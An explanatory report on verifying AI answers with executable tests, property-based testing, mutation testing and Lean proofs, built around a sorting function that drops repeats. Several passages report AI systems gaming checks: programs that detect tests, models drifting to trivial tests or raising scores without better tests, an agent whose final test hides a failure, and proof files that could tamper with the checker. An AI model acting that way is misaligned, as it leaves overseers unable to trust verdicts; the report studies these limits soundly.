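# Checking AI answers with executable tests and formal proofs instead of graders' judgment

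## How answers are graded, tested and formally checked

A person or a second AI model usually judges whether an AI system's answer or program is correct. For some kinds of work, software can check the answer more directly. It can run executable tests, which compare what a program does with what it should do, or check a formal proof, which is an argument written in a language strict enough for software to verify every step. Both techniques are older than today's AI models. They matter for AI because a program's confident or tidy appearance can sometimes sway a reader's judgment but doesn't affect the result of running it.

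### Graders and presentation effects

In this report, a grader is a person or an AI model that reads an answer and judges whether it is correct. Engineers often use the word more broadly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, uses it for any logic that scores the work, including simple scripts. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it excludes scripts, which score an answer without forming an impression of it.

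Developers use graders in training and in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method arose for goals nobody could write down exactly. For example, no formula can determine whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, complete and helpful. It also helps that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. AI models now do much of this comparing, since they cost less than people. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes how software developers turn to AI judges when they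 lack adequate tests or the time for full human review, for instance to rank several candidate repairs before anyone runs them.

Preferring an answer is a weaker judgment than calling it correct. Lambert points out that the answer people choose is often just the better of the options, and all of them may be wrong. Preference data also contain biases towards longer answers or a particular formatting style, which the trained model can inherit.

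Those biases are presentation effects, meaning changes in a grader's verdict caused by how an answer looks or sounds while its correctness stays the same. Researchers can isolate one by holding the answer fixed and altering a single cue around it. Zhao and colleagues do this with cues such as the order in which a judge sees two pieces of code, or a hint that an authority backs one of them. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) lists several cues inside the code itself, including a comment that reads "Correct code", meaningless names in place of sensible ones, and a comment that misdescribes the task. The definition covers shifts in either direction. If a confident tone wins a pass for a correct answer, that is also a presentation effect, though it will go unnoticed because the verdict is right.

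### A sorting function that loses values

Suppose someone asks an AI model for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest. The model replies with a function and says it correctly sorts any list, including empty lists and lists with negative numbers.

```python
def sort_list(items):
    """Return the items in ascending order."""
    values = set(items)      # gather the values
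    return sorted(values)    # arrange them in order
```

A hurried reader could reasonably approve this code. The names fit, the comments seem to match the lines beside them, and the last line calls Python's reliable built-in sort. The code handles empty lists and negative numbers correctly. The reader tries [3, 1, 2] mentally, gets [1, 2, 3], and moves on.

The error is in the line that gathers the values into a Python `set`, which holds each value only once, so repeats disappear before sorting. Given [2, 2, 1], the function returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2], with no error message. A shop that sorted its sale prices with this function would lose all but one of the sales at each price, and the output would still look neat. The function's description makes the error harder to notice because the unusual cases it mentions are ones the code handles correctly.

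An exercise in *Specifications for a Sorting Program*, from a university course, gives students the input (7, 7, 2, 3, 6) and the output (2, 3, 5, 6, 7). A test that checked only order and length would accept this output, even though it is missing one 7 and contains a 5 that was not in the input.

Saying exactly what went wrong requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what a correct answer must do or prove. The lecture notes *Working with Specifications* specify sorting with two conditions, where *xs* is the input list and *ys* is the output.

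1. The output is in order: for any two positions *i* < *j* in *ys*, the value at *i* is at most the value at *j*.
2. Nothing appears or disappears: every value occurs as many times in *ys* as in *xs*.

The faulty function meets condition 1 on every list of whole numbers but breaks condition 2 whenever a value repeats. For example, given [2, 2, 1], it returns a list with only one 2. People who ask for a sorted list rarely mention the second condition because it seems obvious, but a machine can check it only if somebody writes it down.

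### Unit tests

A unit test is code that runs a program on a chosen input and passes if the result matches the expected one. In Lambert's example, three tests check that a function for computing Fibonacci numbers returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10. In training, no grader reads the code. A common rule gives the model a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit.

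A person still has to choose the inputs and supply the correct outputs, and a test's usefulness depends heavily on that choice. In *Introduction to Property Based Testing*, Keles illustrates a unit test for sorting with the input [2, 1, 3, 4] and the expected result [1, 2, 3, 4]. The faulty function passes this test because no value in the list repeats. It fails a test on [2, 2, 1], however confident the description that came with it. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that reading code to check it is tedious, but once someone has written tests with ample coverage, checking any further solution is quick. The labour and judgment therefore go into writing the tests.

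### Property-based tests

In a property-based test, a person states a rule that must hold for every input of a certain kind, instead of choosing the inputs. The software then generates many such inputs and checks the rule on each. Keles credits the method to Koen Claessen and John Hughes, who built the first such tool, QuickCheck, in 1999. Hypothesis, a widely used Python version, tries 100 random inputs by default. If one breaks the rule, Hypothesis returns the simplest failing input it can find, which makes the fault easier to understand. If none does, the test shows only that the search found no counterexample. *Working with Specifications* explains that the method relies on sampling because, although checking the result for one particular list is easy, no program can take an arbitrary function and determine with certainty whether it sorts every list.

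The person now supplies the rule, and a rule can be wrong just as an answer can. The Hypothesis tutorial tests a sorting function by comparing its output with that of Python's built-in sort, which exposes the faulty function as soon as a random list contains a repeat. The Hypothesis welcome page illustrates "sort correctness" with a different rule, which requires the output to be in order and to have the same *set* of values as the input. The faulty function passes this test on every list of whole numbers, because converting a list to a set discards repeats just as the function does. For example, the input [2, 2, 1] and the output [1, 2] both reduce to the set {1, 2}.

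### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. Two of the best known are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). The input is a formal statement, which is a theorem or requirement written in the assistant's language, and a proof of it. The kernel, a small part of the system, makes the final check and accepts or rejects the proof. In Lean, the kernel does nothing else. The impossibility that limits property-based testing is not an obstacle here because a person or an AI model finds the proof, and the kernel only has to verify its steps.

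This extra work allows an accepted proof to cover every input. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the *Software Foundations* textbooks, defines a sorting algorithm in Rocq as a function whose output, for every list, is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. Nobody can prove that the faulty function meets this definition, because it fails on [2, 2, 1].

A person must still supply a formal statement that means what it should, and, as the textbook puts it, "you can't prove that you have the right specification." The textbook gives a second, quite differently worded definition of "in order" and proves that the two definitions agree, which raises confidence but doesn't prove that the specification is right. Swamy and Lahiri (2026) argue in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* that even careful reading misses gaps, and they suggest another safeguard. For a sorting function,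 they prove from the specification alone that the list [3, 1, 2] can only come out as [1, 2, 3]. That proof would fail if the specification were too loose to rule out other results.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person first write the theorem statement in a trusted place, and that a separate tool then rebuild the proof in isolation and confirm that it proves that exact statement. This procedure still assumes that the logic and the kernel are sound, and that there is no human error or "misleading presentation of the theorem statement".

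### False accepts and false rejects

A check makes a false accept when it passes a wrong answer and a false reject when it fails a right one. Whether an answer is right depends on what the person who asked for the work wanted, because a test is always correct when judged by its own code.

A hurried reader who passes the sorting function that drops duplicates makes a false accept, and a test suite whose lists contain no repeats produces the same error. If a tester wrongly believes that sorting removes duplicates and writes [1, 2] as the expected output for [2, 2, 1], that test produces both errors, because it fails every correct function and passes the faulty one.

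False rejects in practice tend to come from tests that require something the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real bugs in open-source Python projects. The models cannot see the tests while working. Some of the tests failed before the project's own programmers fixed the bug and passed afterwards. Others passed both times and are there to catch repairs that break something else. In this example, a user had reported that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. Making the setting work is a sensible response to the report, but a model that did only that would fail.

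### Where human impressions come back in

The case for mechanical checks is that a confident comment cannot change what the sorting function returns for [2, 2, 1]. Anthropic makes the same point about an AI agent that books flights. Its last message may announce that the booking is done, but a check can look for the reservation in the airline's database. People's impressions still affect these checks, though. Someone has to think of testing [2, 2, 1], someone wrote the rule about sets and found it convincing, and someone has to read a formal statement, perhaps in a hurry or with a reassuring comment above it. We therefore need to weigh how much human impression these checks remove and where it re-enters. For some work the question hardly arises, because no full check exists. Wei notes that verifying every claim in an essay may take longer than writing the essay.

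Theoretical arguments can establish exactly what follows from a passed test or an accepted proof, but not how good the tests people write are. Researchers measure that with audits, in which they recheck existing tests or formal statements and count the faulty ones. The counts hold for the collections examined and depend on the auditors' own reading. Controlled experiments can show cause, for instance that a comment changed a grader's verdict or that training against a test led a model to exploit it, though the conditions may differ from ordinary use. A case report shows that a particular failure can happen and how it came about, but not how common it is. Expert reviewers can notice problems nobody thought to test for, such as working code that no one could maintain. They are also graders, and presentation can sway them too.

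## What passing a test shows: the theoretical argument

Python ignores comments when it runs a program, and renaming a variable doesn't change its value. So the sorting function that loses repeated values will still return [1, 2] for the input [2, 2, 1] if someone deletes its comments, adds new ones praising the code, or renames `values` to `x7`. All these versions fail a unit test that expects [1, 2, 2]. In this sense, tests remove presentation effects by construction, and no experiment is needed to show it.

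Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, write a verdict as O(*c*, *t*), which equals 1 if program *c* passes test *t* and 0 if it fails. The program affects the verdict only through what it does when it runs, so two programs that behave alike on the test's input get the same verdict, however different their code looks. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, represent each wrong program as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each test it fails and a 0 for each test it passes. A flattering comment in the code cannot change any entry in that row, but it could sway a grader, who reads the comments along with the code.

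The guarantee has limits. Renaming the sorting function would break any test that calls it by name. Wording can also be part of the behaviour, as with the scikit-learn test that required a warning in exact words. And a program can look for signs that it is running inside a test and behave differently there. Any model that optimizes against the check could write such a program.

Comments can't affect the verdict of any test, but a test may still fail to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Nunez and Najafirad score a test by how much its verdicts reveal about which programs are correct, so a test that passes every program scores zero, even though it is immune to presentation. They devised the score for training setups in which one model writes both programs and tests. If developers reward the tests for the share of programs that pass, the model drifts towards trivial tests.

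### Where impressions get back in

A tester who chooses inputs after reading the answer may be influenced by how it is presented. The faulty function's description mentions empty lists and negative numbers, so a tester might try only those, see both tests pass and stop. The presentation effect then acts through the choice of tests instead of directly on the verdict, which makes it harder to notice. Writing the tests before looking at any answer prevents this.

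AI test writers also miss cases. Nunez and Najafirad note that tests sampled from one model cluster on the most likely inputs, so their verdicts tend to agree. By their formula, *k* tests whose verdicts correlate at ρ are equivalent to only about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so sixteen tests with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two. *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of programming problems, shows how much the choice of input matters. For OpenAI's o4-mini model at its high setting, the 20 random tests per problem lowered the pass rate by 2.5 percentage points, while 10 tests of small, awkward cases lowered it by 10.2.

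Determining the expected outputs is hard without a trusted solution. Zheng and colleagues start with a slow program that tries every possibility, which gives reliable outputs for small inputs. They keep only the faster programs that match it on those inputs, then take the majority output of these programs on large inputs. If there is no majority, an AI model chooses between the two most common outputs, or the pipeline drops the input. On an existing set of problems with human-written tests, 94.5% of the resulting tests were correct. The majority can still be wrong when several programs share a mistake, and the model that chooses between outputs is itself a grader.

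The last opening for judgment comes after a test fails, when somebody decides whether to believe the failure. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent test the rule that a Python date library's `easter()` function should always return a Sunday. It returned other days for various years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that they intended this, because the two calendar systems differ, though they agreed it was confusing. They gave a reason for overriding the test, but an override can also be hidden. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reported a failure in a PyTorch function when a call gave it no dimensions to rearrange. The agent's final test never makes such a call, so anyone who ran only that test would see a pass.

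### How many passes it takes

Suppose a fault shows itself on a share *p* of the inputs that a test might draw. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For the sorting function, *p* is the share of lists that contain a repeat. If a list has five whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, the chance of no repeat is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.903, because each new number must differ from those already drawn. So about 9.7% of lists expose the fault, and ten random lists will all miss it about 36% of the time. With a wider range, repeats are rarer and the tests miss the fault much more often.

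| Five values from | Lists with a repeat | 10 lists all miss | 100 lists all miss | 1,000 lists all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 9.7% | 36% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The function is equally wrong in every row, but in the bottom row a tester would need about 300,000 lists for a 95% chance of catching the error.

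The same formula gives a bound on undetected faults. Suppose *n* tests have all passed. The larger *p* is, the less likely this result would be, and setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the value of *p* at which it would happen only one time in twenty. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, that value is roughly 3/*n*. After *n* passes and no failures, *p* is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred passes give a bound of 3% and a thousand give 0.3%, but no finite number gives zero.

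This bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the tests were. A thousand clean lists from the bottom row would justify the conclusion that fewer than 0.3% of such lists trigger a fault, which is true. That conclusion doesn't cover the shop's lists of sale prices, nearly all of which contain repeats and make the function fail. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, note that when random inputs match those a system meets in use, testers can estimate how long it will run between failures. If other programmers will reuse a function in ways nobody can foresee, testers have no such distribution to match.

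The formula doesn't apply to hand-picked tests, because they aren't a random sample. Passing twenty of them doesn't justify a bound of 3/20. But a person who thinks to test repeated values and writes down [2, 2, 1] is certain to catch the sorting fault, which a thousand random lists may miss.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, he allowed an exception in the same text for functions with finitely many possible inputs, because a tester can try them all. For example, there are ten billion lists of five values from 1 to 100, and a machine checking a million a second would finish in under three hours. Even a tiny complete set can be more useful than a large sample. Only seven lists have at most two elements, each of them 1 or 2,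 and the faulty function fails on one of these, [1, 1].

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A sorting function accepts lists of any length, so nobody can test it on every input. Nor can any program examine a function's code and always tell whether it sorts correctly, a limit that follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

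To prove this for sorting, suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given function sorts every list. For any program M, we can write a function that runs M, ignores M's output, and then correctly sorts the list it was given. If M eventually stops, the function sorts every list. If M runs forever, the function never returns anything. The checker's answer would reveal whether M stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

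This rules out an automatic checker that can judge the correctness of every program, whether it generates tests, analyses code or runs an AI model. A checker can still settle many particular programs if it sometimes answers "don't know". Proof assistants also avoid this limit, because they only check a proof that somebody else has found. Finding faults is also easier than ruling them out. If a function returns a wrong output for some list, a tester who works through all lists in order will eventually reach that list, but the tester can never stop at a particular list and declare the function correct.

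Turing's result also affects test suites. When a program has run for a while without producing an answer, there is no general way to determine whether it is slow or stuck, so testers set a time limit. Zheng and colleagues allow three times the running time of the fastest solution they trust. Any such limit can reject a correct program for being slow.

### Property-based testing, step by step

For most programs, then, a tester has to sample inputs. Property-based testing makes large samples practical because the tester doesn't have to work out an expected output for each input. Claessen and Hughes built QuickCheck for Haskell, where most functions only turn inputs into outputs and are easy to test one at a time.

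The programmer first writes the property, a rule in ordinary code that returns true or false. In one of Claessen and Hughes's examples, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same answer as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order. The rule doesn't specify the reverse of any particular list. In their illustration, a version of the rule that doesn't swap the order fails on the first test.

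The generator is the code that produces inputs. QuickCheck supplies generators for common types such as whole numbers and lists, and programmers write their own for other types. By default, QuickCheck draws 100 inputs, starting with short lists of small numbers and moving to longer lists and larger numbers. This helps expose the sorting fault, because numbers drawn from a narrow range often repeat.

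A generator can also produce mostly inputs that test very little. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a value into an ordered list, and had QuickCheck discard random lists that weren't already in order. All 100 tests passed. But long random lists are rarely in order, so most of the remaining lists were very short, and in their sample run only 19 of the 100 had more than one element. A function that handled only empty and one-element lists correctly would have passed at least 81 of those tests. Claessen and Hughes warn of a "false sense of security" and recommend looking at what the generator produced. They replaced this one with a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

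When an input breaks the property, the tool tries smaller variants of it until it finds a failing input that a person can easily read. Andy Gill, an early user, added this step to QuickCheck. Suppose the sorting function fails on [88, 17, 42, 17, 5]. The tool drops the 88, finds that the shorter list still fails, and keeps the shorter list. It removes the 42 and the 5 the same way. Dropping either 17 makes the failure disappear, so the tool keeps both and tries smaller values for the pair until it reaches [0, 0], which makes it clear that the function mishandles repeated values.

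David MacIver brought property-based testing to Python with Hypothesis, which he released in 2015 (MacIver, *In praise of property-based testing*, Increment, 2019). Many newer libraries, including Hypothesis, generate random bytes and interpret them as lists, numbers or other structures. This approach is attractive because the library can shrink any input automatically, so programmers no longer have to write a shrinker for each type of data (Keles, *Ephyra*, 2026).

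None of this machinery makes up for a weak property. If the property is only "the output is in order", the faulty sorting function passes no matter how many lists are tested, while the full specification catches it on the first list with a repeat. Weak properties are easy to write. The instructions that Maaz and colleagues gave their AI agent include the sample property `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, which ignores repeats, as does the set comparison on the Hypothesis welcome page.

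### Properties written by AI models

Maaz and colleagues ran their agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and its documentation, proposed rules, wrote Hypothesis tests, and examined each failure before reporting it as a bug. It produced 984 reports, at about $5.56 each. The researchers had a model rank the reports, then reviewed by hand a sample of 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% both real and worth reporting to the maintainers. Under a stricter ranking, 18 of the top 21 reports were valid. One report described a bug in NumPy, the standard numerical library, that could produce negative samples from a distribution that has only non-negative values. The maintainers accepted a fix.

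These percentages depend on considerable human judgment. Before the two reviewers discussed their differences, their agreement score was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hypothesis had shown conclusively that each test failed, but the reviewers often disagreed about whether the failure was a bug.

Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with a newer model on ten large programs, including PostgreSQL, the GCC compiler and PyTorch. Of 30 distinct failures sampled from its tests, 9 exposed real faults, compared with 4 of 30 for a simpler tool that never runs the tests it writes. In a separate search for bugs, an AI agent discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected 3, with the rest pending. Others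 had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. Of the 180 reports, 24 described crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions, and the other 156 described wrong results, which a tool that watches only for crashes would have missed.

Comparing 9 in 30 with 109 against 3 gives a rough idea of how much sorting happens between a failed test and an accepted bug. This sorting isn't specific to AI. Claessen and Hughes found that their own errors were split about evenly among the generator, the specification and the program, so only about a third were faults in the code under test. They still valued the errors in the specification, since each one showed that they had misunderstood what their program did.

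### Measuring a test suite by planting faults

A test suite that passes a correct program might be thorough or empty. Mutation testing distinguishes the two by making small deliberate changes to a working program and counting how many the suite detects. Testers call each altered copy a mutant, and the share the suite detects is its mutation score. Suppose someone introduces four faults, one at a time, into a correct sorting function and tests each mutant on the random lists, some of which contain repeated values.

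| Check | Reverses the order | Returns the list unsorted | Drops the smallest value | Drops repeats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test on [2, 1, 3, 4] | caught | caught | caught | missed | 3 of 4 |
| Random lists, "in order" | caught | caught | missed | missed | 2 of 4 |
| Random lists, "in order, same set of values" | caught | caught | caught | missed | 3 of 4 |
| Random lists, "in order, same values equally often" | caught | caught | caught | caught | 4 of 4 |

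One hand-written example is a better test than any number of random lists checked only for order. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted faults in code covered by real property-based tests and found that, of the faults the tests caught, 76% were caught within the first 20 inputs. Most of those faults therefore had a large *p* in the escape formula. After the first 20 inputs, running more through the same test adds little, and a better rule or generator would probably help more.

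Some mutations don't change a program's behaviour. A mutant that copies the list before sorting it gives the right answer every time, so no test can or should catch it. When a mutant survives, the tester must decide whether the suite is weak or the mutant is harmless. Rice's theorem rules out an automatic method that decides this correctly for every program, so in the hard cases a person has to read the code and judge.

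The choice of faults can also inflate the score. If 95 of 100 wrong programs crash on an empty list, a suite with one test for empty lists scores at least 95%. To remove this redundancy from real wrong submissions to programming contests, Luo and colleagues first discarded programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. They represented each remaining program's test results as a row of ones and zeros, and kept a set in which no row is a combination of the others. This reduced over 2.2 million submissions to 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems. Even the best AI method of writing tests rejected only about 60% of them.

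In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries and asked AI agents to find them with property-based tests. They chose faults that the libraries' own tests missed and that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. An agent earned credit for a fault only if one of its tests failed with the fault in place and passed with it removed. Models found between 42% and 83% of the faults. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% when told to write property-based tests covering the whole documentation, but 39% when told only to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after exposing one fault.

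They report that the two kinds of test missed faults for different reasons. Without instructions to use properties, the agents wrote ordinary example tests, and 59% of the sampled failures came from an incorrect expected value. With properties, most of the sampled failures came from the input generator. In 31% the agent had told Hypothesis to discard exactly the inputs that would have triggered the fault, and in another 31% it had drawn values from the wrong range.

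Keles had AI agents improve their generators using similar scores, such as the share of the code that the tests reached, and this work found 349 bugs in 14 programs. He also found that an agent can raise a score without making the tests any better at finding faults, and he considers designing scores that resist this an open problem.

### Tests that change their verdict

The invariance argument assumes that running the same test on the same program always gives the same result. Some tests, which programmers call flaky, can give different results because they depend on timing, the order in which other tests ran, or random numbers. When Jing and colleagues scored their example-based tests a second time, only 2 of 7,699 verdicts changed, but they had chosen faults that trigger predictably and had kept files, networks and clocks out of the tests.

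Unstable tests first cause false rejects. If each of 100 tests randomly fails a correct program 1% of the time, the program passes the whole suite only 37% of the time. Programmers then get used to rerunning failed suites, which causes false accepts. Ten random lists of five values from 1 to 100 catch the faulty sorting function 64% of the time, but a programmer who allows three attempts and stops at the first pass will accept the function 74% of the time.

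This mistake is easy to make with property-based tests, because the same program can fail on one set of random inputs and pass on the next. Fixing the random seed makes the verdict repeatable, but then every run tests the same inputs. The usual compromise is to keep drawing new inputs, but save every one that fails and replay it on each later run. For example, if [0, 0] is saved, the sorting function will fail on it in every run until someone fixes the function.

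## What a checked proof shows: the theoretical argument

No tester can try every list, but a proof can cover them all because it reasons from what every list has in common. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that software is needed in practice.

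### From a proof to a verdict

A Lean file contains a formal statement followed by a proof. This short example is about three natural numbers, which in Lean are the whole numbers from 0 up.

```lean
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a ≤ b) (h2 : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c :=
  Nat.le_trans h1 h2
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that if *a* is at most *b* and *b* is at most *c*, then *a* is at most *c*. The names `h1` and `h2` stand for proofs of the two assumptions. The last line is the proof, which applies `Nat.le_trans`, a library theorem that combines two such inequalities into one.

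According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter, a parser next turns the characters into a structured tree. The elaborator translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the language people write in, and fills in details the author left out. The kernel then checks the result.

In the core language, each statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the type the author declared. Here, `Nat.le_trans` takes a proof of *x* ≤ *y* and a proof of *y* ≤ *z*, and returns a proof of *x* ≤ *z*. Since `h1` proves *a* ≤ *b* and `h2` proves *b* ≤ *c*, the middle term is *b* in both, and the result has the declared type, *a* ≤ *c*. If the author had put `h2` before `h1`, the middle terms would be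 *c* and *a*, and Lean would reject the proof even though the theorem is true. A rejection therefore shows only that this particular proof fails.

Few authors write core-language proofs by hand. Most use commands called tactics to build them. Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* shows that the tactic `decide` proves 2 + 2 = 4 with a very short core proof, because the kernel does the calculation while checking the proof. The kernel should reject a wrong proof whether it comes from a buggy tactic or an AI model.

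Retrying a proof is also safe, unlike rerunning an unstable test until it passes. If an AI model submits ten thousand proofs of a false theorem, a correct kernel will reject them all, because a false theorem has no valid proof. If the kernel has a bug, though, each attempt is another chance of hitting it.

### How a finite proof covers every input

Insertion sort shows how a short proof can cover every list. The function returns an empty list unchanged. For any other list, it sets the first value aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first value where it belongs. To prove that the output is always in order, an author needs two facts.

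1. The output for the empty list is in order.
2. Inserting a value into a list that is in order gives another list that is in order.

Adding values one at a time to the empty list can produce any list, so these two facts cover lists of every length. This reasoning is called induction, and the kernel has rules for it.

A proof cannot miss an awkward case by chance, as a random test can. Someone trying to prove that the faulty sorting function keeps every value must consider lists in which a value occurs twice, and will get stuck there.

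"Every input" means every input that the statement covers. A Lean theorem about lists of type `Int` applies to whole numbers of any size. But the faulty function is written in Python, so a proof about a Lean copy applies to the original only if the two behave alike. The proof also doesn't establish any property that the statement leaves out. An extremely slow function could still meet both conditions in the specification of sorting, because neither limits running time.

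The gap between a formal definition and what it describes is wider when the subject is a physical system or an attacker. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that the match between a formal definition and real-world constraints is inherently imprecise. He complains that computer security researchers have often set up their formal models in dubious ways that favour the result they want.

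### Why style and authorship don't change the verdict

Translating a proof into the core language removes comments and layout, and variable names don't affect the kernel's check. Paulson compares two ways of building a proof assistant, neither of which uses the author's script to decide whether a proof is valid. Some systems, including Rocq, store the full low-level proof so that a separate program can check it, which satisfies the de Bruijn criterion. Others follow the LCF architecture, in which only one protected part of the program can create theorems, and that part carries out each proof step without recording it.

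So a proof by a famous mathematician and one that an AI model found by trial and error have to pass the same check. Lean's logic even treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. In *We have proof automation now*, the software engineer Adam Langley (2026) concludes that in practice, once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists. He allows two exceptions. When programmers change verified software, they have to repair its proofs, which is easier if the proofs are well organized, and a complicated enough proof can exhaust the checker's memory. The first takes time and the second can make the checker reject a valid proof, but neither makes it accept a wrong theorem.

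Paulson still wants proofs that people can read. Sceptical mathematicians will want assurance that doesn't depend on any computer. A readable proof can also expose a wrong definition, because its steps won't match the reasoning an expert expects.

Authorship does matter in one respect, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. The Lean Language Reference warns that a determined attacker could use them to compromise the user's computer, after which no further check on that machine can be trusted. A hostile author can't make an invalid proof valid, but could tamper with the software that reports whether the proof passed.

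### Two statements that miss their meaning

The sorting example shows what can go wrong with a valid proof. Suppose someone asks for a sorting function and requires only that the output be in order.

```lean
def sortList (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem sortList_ordered (xs : List Int) :
    (sortList xs).Pairwise (fun a b => a ≤ b) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that returns an empty list for any input. The theorem states that, for every list `xs`, each value in the output is less than or equal to every value after it. The proof applies one library rule, that an empty list meets any condition of this kind. Lean correctly accepts the proof, because an empty list has no two values in the wrong order. But a shop that used this function to sort its sale prices would lose all of them.

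The fix is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, written `(sortList xs).Perm xs` in Lean. Nobody can prove this for the function above, since an empty list isn't a rearrangement of [1]. The function that drops repeats fails too. Together, the two conditions determine the output, because a list of whole numbers has only one rearrangement that is in order.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version follows, with the names and order slightly changed.

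```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : Nat, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and `Prop` is Lean's type for statements. This definition compiles, but the statement it defines is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Compiling a definition shows only that it is well formed. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, examines the statement that Anthropic's AI system proved in September 2026. That statement adds the missing conditions that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0.

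The Fermat mistake is the safer of the two. It makes the statement too strong, so anyone who tries to prove it will fail and will probably find out why. The sorting statement is too weak, so the proof succeeds and nothing prompts anyone to recheck the statement. An author can also accidentally write a theorem that applies to no cases, for example by assuming both 3 ≤ *n* and *n* < 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true and easy to prove.

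### What a reader still has to trust

A reader needs to know the definition of every term in the theorem's statement, including symbols that look familiar. Suppose an author puts this line above the sorting theorem.

```lean
instance : LE Int := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

It gives ≤ a new meaning for whole numbers, under which every number is "at most" every other. The theorem looks the same as before, but every function now satisfies it. Lean's users can also invent notation, so checkers can't always display a statement in a form its reader would recognize, as the developer known as ammkrn explains in *Future work and open issues*.

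The elaborator could also mistranslate an honest statement. Henrik Böving (2025), a Lean developer, considers this extremely unlikely to go unnoticed, since the mistranslation would have to be well formed and provable in the way the author expected. This is a good argument about accidental mistranslations, but it doesn't apply to an author who chooses a wrong meaning because it is provable, as with the altered ≤.

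An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and any author can declare one. Someone who declares a contradiction as an axiom can then prove any statement. Authors write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof, and Lean turns this into an axiom as well. The check marks beside a proved theorem in the editor don't reveal a `sorry` in an earlier result that the theorem uses, so the Lean Language Reference recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on.

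Most Lean mathematics needs at most three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection known to be non-empty. If a proof uses compiled code instead of the kernel for a calculation, Lean records an extra axiom, because the reader must then trust the compiler too.

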